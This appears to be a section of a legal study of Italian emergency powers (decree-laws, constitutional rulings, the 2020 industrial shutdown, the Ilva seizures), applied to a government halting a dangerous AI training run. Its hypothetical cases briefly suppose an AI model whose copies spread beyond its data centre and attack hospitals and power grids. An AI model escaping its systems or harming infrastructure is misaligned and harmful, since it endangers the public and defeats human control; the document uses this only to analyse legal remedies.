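Governments in the mid-1990s also abused decree-laws by routinely reissuing those that parliament had failed to convert, so "provisional" rules stayed in force for years. In Judgment 360/1996, which concerned one of a series of reissued decrees on waste recovery, the Court ruled that a government may not repeat the content of a lapsed decree unless it has new grounds of necessity and urgency. In case A, a government without a majority could therefore stop the training run for at most 60 days. It could act again if new tests revealed a further danger, but not based on the old results.

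Parliament can also act unconstitutionally when it converts a decree, by adding unrelated provisions. In early 2011, it amended a decree-law on expiring deadlines to require regions hit by a natural disaster to raise their own taxes before they could receive money from the national civil protection fund. In judgment 22/2012, the Court struck down this requirement because it had nothing to do with the original decree. If a deputy attached a ban on AI training to a decree on flood relief, the Court would probably strike it down too.

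A decree-law may still cover several subjects if they serve a common purpose. During the pandemic, the government used one to narrow the crime of abuse of office, and a criminal court in Catanzaro doubted that this was urgent. Sperti's *La Corte costituzionale ritorna sul controllo sui vizi formali del decreto-legge* analyses judgment 8/2022, in which the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge. The Court accepted that officials' fear of prosecution was slowing public decisions and that the decree was meant to revive the economy.

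### The opera house ruling of 2024

The fullest account of these limits comes from a dispute over a decree-law of May 2023, which ended the contracts of all opera house directors aged 70 or over from 1 June. It affected only one director in Italy, the head of the San Carlo theatre in Naples. He went to court, and a judge provisionally reinstated him.

In the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 146/2024* (2024), the judges found no evidence of urgency in the decree's title and preamble, its other provisions, the debate in parliament or the arguments of the government's lawyers. The preamble referred in general terms to efficient opera houses, and the rest of the decree dealt with social security agencies, deadlines and charitable initiatives. The government said it wanted to harmonise the rules and bring in younger directors. The Court replied that these aims might justify changing the law but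 did not explain why it had to be changed at once.

The Court also explained that unrelated clauses are harmful because Parliament has only 60 days and cannot properly examine a text that covers everything. A decree-law with mixed content becomes a government bill that is guaranteed urgent treatment. The Court added that the government may not interpret "extraordinary cases" so broadly that decree-laws systematically replace ordinary legislation.

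Acierno (2025) counts this as the first time in 16 years that the Court penalised a lack of necessity and urgency. That count depends on how one classifies judgment 220/2013, which annulled a reform of the provinces because such a sweeping change was unsuitable for a decree-law. A permanent licensing system for AI developers might fail for the same reason, while a temporary halt to one type of training would be much easier to defend.

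### A decree-law against one company

In the opera case, the Court did not need to decide whether the decree had unfairly singled out one person, because the decree was void under Article 77. Four years earlier, in a case that followed the collapse of the Morandi bridge in Genoa, it had decided whether a decree unfairly singled out a company.

The Morandi Bridge in Genoa collapsed on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia operated the motorway under a state concession and was responsible for maintaining the bridge. On 28 September the government adopted Decree-law 109/2018, which put a special commissioner in charge of demolition and rebuilding. The commissioner could not hire Autostrade or its affiliates, but Autostrade had to pay for the work. The company challenged the commissioner's appointment and orders in the administrative court of Liguria, which referred the decree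 to the Constitutional Court.

According to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 168/2020* (2020), parliament and the government may regulate an individual case by statute, even where an authority would normally decide it. The Court then reviews the statute strictly, because such a statute could treat one person worse than others without good reason. The legislature does not have to give reasons or follow the rules of administrative procedure unless the Constitution requires it. But the Court must find an objective interest that justifies the measure, and it may look beyond the reasons stated in the text.

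The Court found several such interests in Genoa. The city needed the road restored quickly, and the state had good reason to distrust Autostrade, the company that had let the bridge decay. The Court also mentioned competition, since Autostrade held about half of Italy's motorway network without ever having won it in a tender.

Autostrade argued that the decree punished it before anyone had established its responsibility. The Court replied that excluding the company was a precaution, which required only serious and documented doubts. The infrastructure ministry had accused Autostrade of a grave breach two days after the collapse. Inspectors had questioned the company's chief executive, and they published their report three days before the government adopted the decree. They could not decide between three possible causes of the collapse, but they documented serious failings in Autostrade's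 safety checks.

This reasoning would help the government in case A, where the developer disputes the experts' findings, because the government would not have to prove that the finished model will break into power grids. But it should show the company the test results and let it respond before adopting the decree, because the Court gave some weight to the fact that Autostrade had been able to do so.

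The ruling is a weaker precedent for a halt order, though. Autostrade lost a job that it had a duty to perform but, in the Court's view, no right to insist on, and it kept running its motorways, whereas a halt order would stop the developer's own business. The Court also relied on the principle that the state need not work with a contractor it distrusts, which would not apply if the developer had no contract with the state. A court would therefore probably look harder at whether a milder measure was available, such as letting the run continue under supervision.

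The judgment also leaves open whether the decree met the requirements of Article 77, because the Liguria administrative court had not relied on that article. The Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint about costs as inadmissible, because the Liguria court had not made clear whether Autostrade would get its money back if it turned out not to be responsible. A developer that had to pay for safety tests during a halt could raise the same issue.

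Italian companies cannot challenge a statute directly in the Constitutional Court. A judge in another court must refer it, which takes time. The Constitutional Court published its Genoa ruling on 27 July 2020, a week before the new bridge opened.

### Switching off devices under Decree-law 105/2019

The network security decree of 2019 contains the Italian power that comes closest to a halt order for technology. The decree created a "national cybersecurity perimeter" of public bodies and companies whose computer systems support essential services or functions of the state. Members have to report incidents and meet security standards. The government notifies each member separately and doesn't publish the list.

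Article 5 allows the prime minister to have devices or products in such systems switched off, completely or in part, under the following conditions:

- There is a grave and imminent risk to national security connected with the vulnerability of networks, information systems or computer services.
- A committee of ministers responsible for national security has voted for the measure.
- The measure is indispensable and proportionate, and lasts only as long as is strictly necessary to remove or reduce the specific risk.
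- The prime minister informs Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, within 30 days.

The prime minister can act without a declared emergency or a prior vote in parliament. An imminent risk is enough, so the prime minister does not have to wait for harm to occur. Article 5 does not require a hearing and provides no compensation.

No use of this power seems to have become public. A prime minister could still have used it without the public knowing, because Copasir meets in secret and a company in the perimeter would have little reason to disclose that its equipment was unsafe.

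The power is meant for weak points in a network, such as a router with a hidden back door. If an electricity company used such routers, the prime minister could have them disconnected. In case A, however, the government wants to stop the chips running a dangerous AI model, which are in the developer's data centre, while the vulnerable systems belong to the electricity grid. Article 5 covers only equipment that operators use in the networks, systems or services concerned. On a natural reading, this means the grid's own devices, and switching those off would cause the blackout that the government fears.

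The data centre also serves banks and public offices and may itself belong to the perimeter, so a government lawyer could argue that the chips are devices in a protected system. But the risk would not come from a vulnerability of that system unless the unfinished model had found a way to break out of it. In case B, the prime minister could use Article 5 to disconnect infected hospital computers, and perhaps servers in the data centre if the copies were spreading from there. The government would probably need a new decree-law to stop the training run itself. Parliament could then add the missing power permanently when converting that decree-law, as long as the subject stayed the same.

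### Emergency tool or ordinary legislation

The Italian parliament frequently converts decree-laws. Camera dei deputati's *Conversione di decreti-legge al 13 luglio 2026* (2026) lists 117 conversions between November 2022 and mid-July 2026, including 37 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 32 in 2025. Some dealt with floods, earthquakes or weapons for Ukraine, and several with the Ilva steelworks. Others concerned sport, the school year and organising the Pope's funeral.

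These laws make up a large share of all legislation, with 37 of 83 laws in 2023 and 28 of 86 in 2024, according to Camera dei deputati's *Produzione legislativa nella XIX legislatura* (2026). The present government adopted 26 of the 27 decree-laws issued in the first seven months after parliament convened in October 2022, according to Camera dei deputati's *La legislazione nazionale* (2023).

Critics object most to how parliament handles the decrees. Antonucci (2024) calls this "alternating unicameralism", meaning that one house examines and amends the decree while the other can only approve the result before time runs out. In the official list, 115 of the 117 conversions passed each house only once, which supports this description. In 65 cases the government also made at least one of the votes a question of confidence, so rejecting the decree would have brought the government down. If it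 did this with a decree that stopped a training run, members of the majority who doubted the evidence would find it very hard to vote no.

A government can even use a decree-law to enact measures from a bill that parliament is still debating. The Chamber passed a public security bill in September 2024, and the Senate was still working on it when the government moved most of its content into a decree-law in April 2025. Both houses converted the decree under confidence votes by early June. The only apparent urgency was the government's wish to finish the process.

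Defenders of the practice argue mainly that Italian legislation is slow. Both houses have equal powers and must agree on the same text, and an ordinary bill can go back and forth between them with no deadline. A decree-law forces a decision within 60 days, and voters know who is responsible for it. The European Union's recovery fund strengthened this argument, because Italy received its instalments only if it met fixed targets on time. Acierno, however, argues that carrying out the recovery plan made existing abuses worse. In 2024 the Constitutional Court accepted part of the defence. It recognised that a government and its majority naturally act together, but held that this cannot justify depriving parliament of its role.

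Commentators disagree about how much the 2024 ruling changed. Fabrizzi (2024), in *Una sentenza necessaria*, considers it a point of no return, whereas Dickmann (2024), an official of the Chamber, describes it in *Gli eccessi della decretazione d'urgenza* as consolidating and codifying earlier case law. Dickmann's more modest reading fits the figures better so far, since Parliament converted more decree-laws in 2025 than in 2024, and another 16 between January and mid-July 2026.

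The figures are also weak evidence of whether a halt order would survive constitutional review. Most decree-laws never reach the Constitutional Court, and the clauses it struck down were mostly unrelated to the main subject of their decrees. A short decree that dealt only with a dangerous training run, and described the test results in its preamble, would avoid that defect.

Members of parliament have proposed amending Article 77 to curb the practice. The Court suggested a simpler remedy, which is for the houses to make more use of Article 72. That article already lets each house provide a shortened procedure for urgent bills, so the constitution would not need amending. This would suit expiring deadlines and school rules, but it would hardly replace the decree-law where a government has to stop something the next morning.

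## Italy's industrial shutdown of March 2020

On 22 March 2020 the Italian government ordered most of the country's industry to stop from the next day. It used a prime-ministerial decree, an administrative act that requires neither the President's signature nor a parliamentary vote. Its legal basis was a decree-law from February that allowed the prime minister to take almost any measure against the coronavirus.

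### From the state of emergency to the closure of factories

On 31 January 2020 the Council of Ministers declared a six-month state of emergency under the Civil Protection Code, a 2018 statute on earthquakes, floods and other disasters. Italy then had two confirmed COVID-19 cases, both tourists from China. The declaration released an initial €5 million and allowed the head of the Civil Protection Department to issue ordinances, but it did not order any closures.

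The restrictions came with Decree-law 6/2020 of 23 February, which required the authorities to take every adequate and proportionate measure to contain the virus in towns with a case of unknown origin. Its examples included stopping companies' work. Article 2 also allowed "further" measures outside these towns, without specifying them. The prime minister chose the measures by decree after consulting ministers and regional presidents. Parliament converted the decree-law into law after 11 days.

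The Camera dei deputati's parliamentary briefing *Misure urgenti per fronteggiare l'emergenza epidemiologica da COVID-19* traces how the restrictions spread. On 21 February, the health minister and the president of Lombardy suspended most work in ten towns around Codogno. On 11 March, a prime-ministerial decree closed restaurants and most shops nationwide but allowed factories to continue if they adopted safety protocols. The decree of 22 March then halted work at most factories.

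### How the order worked on a factory

The *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei ministri 22 marzo 2020* (2020), published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, suspended all industrial and commercial production except activities listed in an annex by ATECO code, the number that Italy's official classification assigns to each type of business. A company making kitchen furniture (code 31) was not on the list and had to stop, while a drug manufacturer (code 21) could continue. No authority had to notify either company. The minister for economic development could change the list by decree, and on 25 March he removed some activities.

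A furniture maker had until 25 March to wind down its operations and ship finished goods. Office staff could then keep working from home. To keep its machines running, the company had to qualify for one of several exceptions. The prefect, the national government's representative in each province, supervised these exceptions.

| Activity | What the company had to do | What the prefect could do |
|---|---|---|
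| Supplying a listed activity or an essential service | Notify the prefect and name the customers | Suspend the work |
| Running a continuous process that could not stop without serious damage to the plant or danger of an accident | Notify the prefect | Suspend the work |
| Aerospace, defence and other production of strategic importance to the economy | Obtain authorisation first | Refuse authorisation |
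| Making or delivering medicines, medical devices or food | Nothing | No specific power |

A glassworks whose furnace would crack if it cooled could keep operating once it had notified the prefect, because the decree treated the work as lawful until the prefect suspended it. An aircraft manufacturer, however, had to stay closed while it waited for the prefect's reply. This rule was probably stricter because "strategic importance" is so vague that almost any large company could claim it.

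Disobeying the decree was at first a minor crime, punishable by up to three months' detention or a fine of up to €206. From 26 March the prefect could instead impose an administrative fine of €400 to €3,000, and parliament later lowered the maximum to €1,000. A large manufacturer could easily afford these fines, but the authorities could also close a business for five to 30 days, which was a more serious threat to a company that hoped to reopen soon.

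The decree applied until 3 April. Two later decrees extended the suspension to 3 May, and most of the remaining factories could reopen on 4 May.

### Software companies and data centres

The annex exempted all information and communication services (codes 58 to 63) and scientific research and development (code 72). Data centres had no entry of their own, but they could stay open because code 63 includes data processing and hosting. Software development comes under code 62, so an AI developer could also have carried on as usual. Even without the exemption, the training run could have continued with the engineers at home, as in Spain.

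A list of codes would be a poor way to stop a training run, because no code covers only the training of AI models, and removing codes 62 and 63 from the list would have affected the companies that keep banks' and hospitals' systems running. A halt order would have to describe the activity itself, for example by the amount of computing power used, and could not contain a general exception for remote work.

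### How many firms and workers stopped

On 25 March the employers' federation Confindustria told the Senate that the decree could block about 70% of the productive economy, but its *Decreto Cura Italia* (2020) does not explain how it calculated this figure. On the same day the national statistics office, Istat, estimated in its submission *Covid 2* (2020) that 51.2% of firms in industry and services could still operate. Suspended sectors employed about 7.8 million people, a third of all workers. Confindustria's estimate is close to the official one for manufacturing alone, where the sites that could stay open employed only about 33% of the workforce.

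By 22 April, after a limited reopening, the suspension covered 2.1 million firms with 7.1 million workers, according to Istat's *Affare assegnato sulle iniziative di sostegno ai comparti dell'industria* (2020). Just under 48% of all firms were suspended, and almost two-thirds of firms in industry.

These figures count everyone in a suspended sector, including people who worked from home and companies that used an exception. In May, Istat surveyed a sample of about 90,000 firms with at least three workers. *Situazione e prospettive delle imprese nell’emergenza sanitaria Covid-19* (2020) found that 45% of firms, with 27.5% of workers, had remained closed until 4 May. Of all firms, 38.3% had done so because of the government's decree and 6.7% by choice. Another 22.5% had closed at first but reopened before 4 May, about a quarter of them after requesting an exemption.

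Only 14.5% of companies with 250 or more workers remained closed throughout the shutdown, compared with 48.7% of those with three to nine. About 40% of makers of machinery, vehicles and other capital goods reopened after requesting an exemption. Big manufacturers often supply essential industries and have lawyers who can draft a notice to the prefect, which may partly explain why fewer large companies stayed closed. An AI developer able to pay for a large training run would have the same advantage, so exceptions to a halt order would need to be narrow.

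### The limits in Decree-law 19/2020

Decree-law 19/2020 came into force on 26 March and replaced almost all of Decree-law 6/2020. It listed every measure the prime minister could take. One item allowed him to limit or suspend "other business activities", which covered factories. Each measure had to be proportionate to the actual risk in the area concerned and could last at most 30 days, though he could renew it until the end of the emergency, then set for 31 July.

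The prime minister also had to consult a scientific committee "as a rule". The parliamentary briefing notes that this phrase leaves unclear when he could act without the committee's advice. He had to send each decree to both houses within a day of publication and report to them every two weeks. When converting the decree-law, parliament added a duty to explain planned measures to the houses in advance, except in urgent cases.

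The decree-law also allowed the prefect to order a company to keep operating if the government had not suspended its work and the prefect considered the order absolutely necessary.

The decree of 22 March remained in force under the new rules. The labour lawyer Pascucci, in *Ancora su coronavirus e sicurezza sul lavoro*, saw this as giving parliament some of the control it had lacked, because the conversion vote would now cover the earlier measures. From 23 to 25 March, when companies were still winding down, the only basis for the industrial shutdown was therefore the vague powers in Decree-law 6/2020.

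### The attack on rule by prime-ministerial decree

Critics accepted that the epidemic was urgent but objected to the legal form of the measures. Decree-law 6/2020, issued in February, let the prime minister choose the restrictions through his own decrees, which, unlike a decree-law, did not need parliament to convert them into law. An association named after the jurist Stefano Rodotà told the Constitutional Court that the decree-law was a "blank delegation". It argued that the government was using administrative acts to restrict rights that only a statute may limit.

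Some lower courts agreed with the critics or went further. In July 2020 a justice of the peace in Frosinone annulled a fine, reasoning that the Civil Protection Code did not cover health risks and that the state of emergency was therefore unlawful. This reasoning is weak because Article 16 of the Code lists health risks among those the civil protection service may deal with. In January 2021 a criminal court in Reggio Emilia acquitted two people who had lied to the police about why they were out. It compared the lockdown to house arrest, which only a judge can order, and refused to apply the prime-ministerial decree.

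Another case from Frosinone brought the issue before the Constitutional Court. The police had fined a man €400 for leaving home without a valid reason on 20 April 2020. The justice of the peace argued that the decree-laws had delegated parliament's legislative power to the prime minister. He added that war is the only emergency for which the Constitution provides special powers.

The Corte costituzionale upheld Decree-law 19/2020 in *Sentenza 198/2021* (2021). It relied on a 1977 ruling about prefects' emergency orders, which distinguished orders whose content a statute fixes in advance from those whose content the authority determines itself. With the first type, the authority decides only when and where to apply the measures. The court placed the prime minister's decrees close to this type because Decree-law 19/2020 contained a closed list of measures and required him to choose among them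 in proportion to the risk. It therefore considered that he had carried out the law rather than made it.

The Court never decided whether Decree-law 6/2020 was constitutional. By the time the man went out, a new prime-ministerial decree based on Decree-law 19/2020 had replaced that of 22 March, so the earlier decree-law was irrelevant to his fine. The judges contrasted the earlier decree-law's open clause with the closed list they approved, which suggests that the earlier one would have been harder to defend. They examined only the rules on who may make law, not whether the lockdown met the Constitution's separate requirements for limiting particular rights, such as the freedom of enterprise.

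Lamberti (2022), in *La Corte costituzionale e il salvataggio forzato dei DPCM*, calls the result a forced rescue of the prime-ministerial decrees and criticises the comparison with acts whose content a statute fixes in advance. The criticism has some force, because the item on business activities is very broad. The prime minister could use it to close one type of workshop or nearly all of Italian industry, and parliament had not chosen between them. The Court would presumably answer that the proportionality requirement still limited him and gave judges a standard to apply.

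The Corte costituzionale received four more referrals challenging the same decree-laws and other emergency acts, including the declaration of 31 January. Its *Ordinanza 132/2022* (2022) left all the acts in force.

Judgment 198/2021 shows how a government could halt the training run quickly and on a secure legal basis. A decree-law could let the prime minister suspend the training of models above a certain size for up to 30 days at a time if experts found a serious danger. The prime minister could then react to new test results without another decree-law. A clause allowing any "further measures" against dangerous software would repeat the weakness of Decree-law 6/2020.

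This arrangement would also help the developer, because a prime-ministerial decree is an administrative act that it could challenge directly in the administrative court in Rome, where it could also ask for an interim suspension. In a very urgent case, the president of the court's chamber can rule alone within days, before the full panel meets. The developer could not directly challenge a decree-law or a Spanish alarm decree.

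### Regions and the role of judges

In December 2020 the Alpine region of Valle d'Aosta passed a law on pandemic restrictions with its own list of permitted activities, which the region's president could suspend. In January the Constitutional Court suspended the law while it considered the case, the first time it had suspended any law. Two months later, the court's *Sentenza 37/2021* (2021) struck down these provisions because only the national parliament may legislate on "international prophylaxis", the fight against diseases that cross borders.

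The region could not make the shutdown looser or stricter on its own authority. The ruling concerned disease, so it would not directly prevent a region from banning an AI training run. But the Constitution also reserves state security to the national parliament, and a government that wanted a uniform policy would probably rely on that power.

The Court also held in judgment 37/2021 that parliament could create new instruments for a new kind of crisis and did not have to fight the pandemic through the ordinances in the Civil Protection Code. Cardone (2021), in *Contrasto alla pandemia, “annichilimento” della potestà legislativa regionale*, doubts that parliament should be so free to set aside the civil protection system. The Court's view is more convincing in law, because the Code is an ordinary statute and a later one can depart from it. But this also allows a government to avoid the Code's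 safeguards whenever it finds them inconvenient.

A court in Reggio Calabria thought that a judge had to approve the quarantine of infected people, because it saw compulsory quarantine as a restriction of personal liberty, which Article 13 of the Constitution places under judicial control. The Constitutional Court disagreed. In a press release of April 2022, the Corte costituzionale (2022) said that quarantine restricted only freedom of movement, since it involved no physical coercion and applied to everyone who tested positive. Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 127/2022* (2022) gives the full reasons. According to the summary that the Corte costituzionale (2022) published in May, the authorities could not physically prevent an infected person from leaving, even though leaving was a crime. Quarantine also implied no judgement on a person's character that would require a judge's involvement.

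A court in Aosta raised the same objection in the November 2021 trial of a man accused of leaving his home in La Thuile while infected. The Italian news agency ANSA (2022) reported that the Constitutional Court dismissed the objection as manifestly unfounded in October 2022.

A company has even less reason to expect a judge to approve a halt order beforehand, because Article 41, on private enterprise, has no requirement like Article 13's. The company has to comply first and can challenge the order in court afterwards. If the police arrested an engineer for refusing to switch off the chips, Article 13 would apply to the arrest but not to the halt order.

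### What a civil protection ordinance can do to a company

Civil protection ordinances are the usual instrument after an earthquake or flood, but the government did not use them to close the factories. The Council of Ministers must declare a national emergency before these ordinances can be issued. The Civil Protection Code allows it to do so when a natural or human-caused disaster has occurred or is imminent and calls for extraordinary powers for a limited time. The emergency can last up to 12 months and be extended by up to 12 more. The COVID-19 emergency ran until 31 March 2022, and the government needed a decree-law to cover the last two months.

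The prime minister can then issue ordinances, normally through the head of the Civil Protection Department. An ordinance may override almost any statute. It must give reasons, name the main provisions it sets aside, stay within the limits of the declaration, and respect EU law and the general principles of Italian law. Companies can challenge it in the administrative courts.

These powers mostly help the authorities get work done quickly. If a landslide buried a road below a quarry, for example, an ordinance could let a commissioner hire a construction firm without the usual tender, clear debris from private land and help pay for the quarry owner's repairs. The Code also allows work to reduce the remaining risk, so the commissioner could probably stop blasting in the quarry until engineers had secured the slope.

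Closing a whole industry for weeks would be much harder to justify. The Code describes ordinances as a means of coordinating emergency work and does not list suspending business among their subjects. An ordinance may set aside statutes but not the Constitution, and a court would probably expect a clearer legal basis for such a serious limit on the freedom of enterprise. The government wrote a specific power into Decree-law 18/2020 of 17 March even for requisitioning ventilators and other medical equipment.

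In case B, where the model's copies are attacking hospitals and electricity suppliers, the government could declare a civil protection emergency and use ordinances to provide generators and repair systems. A short halt to the training run might count as reducing the remaining risk, but a decree-law would be a safer legal basis. An emergency declaration would be harder to justify in case A, because the evidence of danger comes from tests of an unfinished model, and a disaster that may follow months later is hardly imminent. The government might point out that it declared the COVID-19 emergency when Italy had only two known cases, but the virus was already killing people in China by then.

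### Compensation

Italian law distinguishes between damages for an unlawful act and an indemnity for a lawful act that imposes a special sacrifice. A company that stops production under a lawful halt order can generally claim an indemnity only if a statute provides for one. Neither Decree-law 6/2020 nor Decree-law 19/2020 provided for an indemnity for the businesses they closed.

The state offered aid instead. It paid part of the wages of workers whose hours had fallen, and 70.2% of the firms in Istat's survey used this or similar support. Confindustria asked for partial relief for lost turnover. In May 2020 the government introduced grants for businesses with annual revenue of up to €5 million whose turnover in April had fallen by more than a third. A furniture maker whose turnover fell from its usual €50,000 a month to zero that April received 15% of the difference, or €7,500.

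The grant did not depend on whether the government had closed the business. A shop that lost most of its customers could receive it even if it had stayed open, and a large car plant was ineligible even if it had been closed. The grant was economic aid, and a company could not cite it as recognition that the state owed compensation for a halt.

Companies had a stronger claim to compensation if the state took their equipment. Decree-law 18/2020 gave owners of requisitioned ventilators an indemnity based on the equipment's market value at the end of 2019, before the pandemic raised prices, while a factory that had to leave its machines idle received no indemnity. As in Spain, an AI developer could probably expect payment for requisitioned chips but not for chips it had to leave idle.

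There are two possible exceptions. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1990 requires an authority to indemnify a permit holder if it permanently revokes the permit because the public interest has changed, but not if it suspends the permit temporarily. The Constitutional Court has also held since 1968 that the state may not indefinitely ban building on land it has earmarked for public use without paying compensation. A developer whose project the state had stopped for years could argue that the same principle applies, but a halt of a few weeks would be far too short.

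If the halt was unlawful, the company can claim damages in the administrative court, either together with its challenge to the order or separately within 120 days. It normally has to show that the authority was at fault. The court deducts losses the company could have avoided, for example by asking for an interim suspension, so a company that waited until the halt ended before suing might receive little.

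This route works best when the order comes from a minister or the prime minister. If a decree-law itself imposed the halt and the Constitutional Court later struck down that decree-law, the developer would probably receive nothing, because Italian courts generally do not award damages for losses caused by an unconstitutional statute.

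## The Ilva steelworks: decree-laws against court-ordered closure

In March 2020 the Italian government closed factories that no court had ordered closed, but at Taranto governments have used decree-laws since 2012 to keep a steelworks running after judges ordered it to stop. The plant, still widely known as Ilva, is one of the largest in Europe and employed about 12,000 people in 2012. The dispute is about its hot area, where coke ovens, blast furnaces and steel shops turn coal and ore into steel beside a residential district.

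### Preventive seizure

An Italian criminal judge can stop an industrial process without any declared emergency by ordering a preventive seizure (*sequestro preventivo*) under Article 321 of the Code of Criminal Procedure. A prosecutor must request the seizure and point to signs of a crime, but no one needs to have been convicted or even charged. The judge can then seize anything connected with the crime if its continued use could aggravate or prolong the crime's consequences or make further crimes easier. In an urgent case, the prosecutor or the police can act first, but a judge must confirm the seizure within days.

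Suppose a tannery is leaking chromium into a river. The judge can seize the leaking tank or the whole works, and can either let the owner keep using the equipment under a custodian's supervision or order a stop. The owner can ask a panel of other judges to review the order, then appeal on points of law to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. If the judge has ordered a stop, the tannery stays shut during these challenges, whereas RWE's lawsuit over Biblis automatically suspended the halt. If the suspicion proves wrong, the owner gets the tannery back but usually no compensation, because Italian law compensates people for unjust detention but not companies for a seizure.

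### The seizure of 2012 and Decree-law 207/2012

On 25 July 2012 a judge in Taranto ordered the seizure of large parts of the steelworks. According to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 85/2013* (2013), the order drew on two expert reports, one on chemical pollution and one on disease. The medical experts attributed roughly 30 deaths a year to industrial emissions, and many hospital admissions of children with respiratory illness. Prosecutors suspected managers of causing an environmental disaster and poisoning food, among other crimes.

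The company lost the right to use the seized plant, and the judge appointed custodians to close it safely. A review panel changed the order in part but confirmed that the hot area had to stop immediately. It could restart only after the repairs the experts had proposed, and with a system for monitoring emissions.

The company kept making steel, so on 22 November the judge seized the steel too, as the product of a crime. Ilva responded by closing other parts of the plant and sending thousands of workers home. On 3 December the government adopted Decree-law 207/2012.

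This decree-law allowed a plant of "strategic national interest" with at least 200 workers to keep operating for up to 36 months despite a seizure, if continued operation was indispensable for jobs and production. It named Taranto as such a plant, returned possession to Ilva and, after parliament amended it, let the company sell all the seized steel. In return, Ilva had to comply with the environmental permit that the environment ministry had revised in October. Breaking the permit's conditions could cost the company up to 10% of its annual turnover.

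### Judgment 85/2013

The judges in Taranto referred the decree-law to the Constitutional Court. They objected that Ilva could now pollute for three years by paying a tenth of its turnover. They also argued that parliament had acted like a higher court by cancelling one particular seizure without changing the law it was based on.

The Constitutional Court upheld the decree-law in May 2013. It reasoned that a seizure is a provisional measure, not a final judgment, and that parliament may change the rules for a plant's future operation. It also found that Ilva had no immunity, because the authorities could still prosecute breaches of the permit and suspend operations.

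The main dispute was about health. The Court held that no fundamental right takes absolute precedence over the others, because a right that expanded without limit would become a "tyrant". Health is a primary value that the state may not sacrifice to other interests, but Parliament could weigh it against employment as long as it preserved the core of both. The Court considered a revised permit, based on the best available techniques and combined with a deadline, a reasonable balance.

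This reasoning depends on timely enforcement of the permit, which did not happen. The 36 months ended on 3 December 2015 (Zirulia, *Alla Corte Costituzionale una nuova questione Ilva*), but governments repeatedly changed and postponed the deadlines for cleaning up the plant (Pagella Politica, *Come si è arrivati allo stop alla produzione dell’ex Ilva*, 2026). The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy in 2019 and 2022 for failing to protect people living nearby.

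Aiuti (2021), in *Il sequestro preventivo*, blames the Constitutional Court for leaving such conflicts to the government. Aiuti argues that the government is exposed to electoral and financial pressure and that its choices over the years fail any proper test of reasonableness. Valente (2026), in *La sconfitta dell'Ilva tra Stato imprenditore e Stato legislatore*, describes a "perennial emergency". The criticism is fair to the governments but less fair to the 2013 judgment, which approved one fixed period and not the later extensions.

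### The decree-law that fell

On 8 June 2015, molten iron from blast furnace 2 sprayed over a 35-year-old worker, Alessandro Morricella, who died four days later. A judge seized the furnace. On 4 July the government adopted Decree-law 92/2015, which allowed production to continue for up to 12 months. The only condition was that Ilva draw up a plan of additional measures within 30 days, according to SteelOrbis' *2015 Ilva decree declared unnconstitutional, Ilva says no impact on production continuity*.

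Parliament never converted the decree-law into law. Instead, it moved the content into another statute that August, as the legal commentary *Caso Ilva* recounts. *L'Ilva di Taranto di nuovo di fronte alla Corte costituzionale* (Frega) reports that the Constitutional Court struck down both versions in March 2018, in judgment 58/2018. The court objected that the legislature had not taken due account of workers' safety although their lives were at risk (Corte costituzionale 2018).

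The 2015 decree-law differed from the 2012 one mainly in who set the conditions and when they began to apply. In 2012 a ministry had already revised the permit, and public authorities could enforce it from the first day. In 2015 the company wrote its own plan, no authority had to approve it, and the furnace could run for a month before the plan existed. The Court concluded that the government had put production first and neglected the workers' right to life and health. It struck down the decree-law even though its time limit was shorter than in 2012, 12 months instead of 36.

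A government that wants to reopen a plant against a judge's order therefore needs an independent public body to set safety conditions that take effect before production resumes. But the ruling came almost three years after the accident. Judges had long since let the furnace restart under conditions they had set themselves, and the company could say that the judgment did not affect production.

### The 2023 decree-law and judgment 105/2024

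Decree-law 2/2023, which the government adopted mainly to support Ilva, turned the exception into a permanent rule for all plants of strategic national interest. If a judge seizes such a plant, production normally continues under a court-appointed administrator and on the judge's conditions. The judge can refuse if production would create a concrete danger to health or safety that no condition can prevent. The decree-law also required the judge to authorise production if the government had already adopted measures that it considered a fair balance.

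A case from Sicily tested this last rule after a judge in Syracuse seized a wastewater plant at Priolo that served refineries and chemical works. According to Pecchioli (2025), the judge argued that the law put economic interests above health and a sound environment. It was also the first such case since the 2022 amendment added health and the environment to Article 41.

In June 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the rule but added a 36-month limit on the government's measures, which must bring the plant back to ordinary standards of environmental protection within that time. Without a time limit, the exception could have permanently replaced the ordinary law. Even the amended Constitution thus allows a government to override a judge for a limited period.

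### The EU ruling in case C-626/22

Residents, rather than a prosecutor, brought the action that finally stopped the hot area. In July 2021 a group of them applied to a civil court in Milan, where the plant's operator has its seat, on behalf of about 300,000 people in and around Taranto. They sought a collective injunction, by which a court can order a company to end conduct that harms or endangers many people. The residents did not have to prove that they were already ill.

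The Milan court asked the EU Court of Justice whether Italy's special rules for Ilva were compatible with the EU directive on industrial emissions. *Sentenza della Corte nella causa C-626/22* (Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea, 2024) summarises the Court's answer of 25 June 2024. Authorities must assess the effects on human health when they issue or review a permit, and an activity that seriously endangers health or the environment must stop. The permit must cover all harmful substances the plant may emit, including those not assessed at first. The state may not keep postponing safety measures once it knows of serious dangers.

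For plants covered by the directive, this leaves much less room for the balancing approved in 2013. EU law takes precedence over Italian statutes, including decree-laws, so an Italian judge must refuse to apply any decree-law that keeps such a plant open despite a serious danger. The EU court left it to the Milan judges to decide whether the Taranto plant posed such a danger.

### The Milan courts and the government in 2025 and 2026

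The operator, Acciaierie d'Italia, had been in special administration since 2024, under government-appointed commissioners. In 2025 a fire led to the seizure of blast furnace 1, which Assonime, the association of Italian joint-stock companies, covers in its report *Fragilità d'acciaio* (2025). That July the environment ministry issued a new permit for up to 6 million tonnes of steel a year until August 2037, according to Studio Cataldi's *Ex Ilva, la tua salute vale più del permesso di produrre* (2026).

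On 26 February 2026 the Milan court disapplied parts of the permit because some of its safety measures lacked sufficiently precise deadlines. It ordered operations in the hot area to stop on 24 August unless the companies first obtained a permit with firm and reasonably short deadlines. Both sides appealed.

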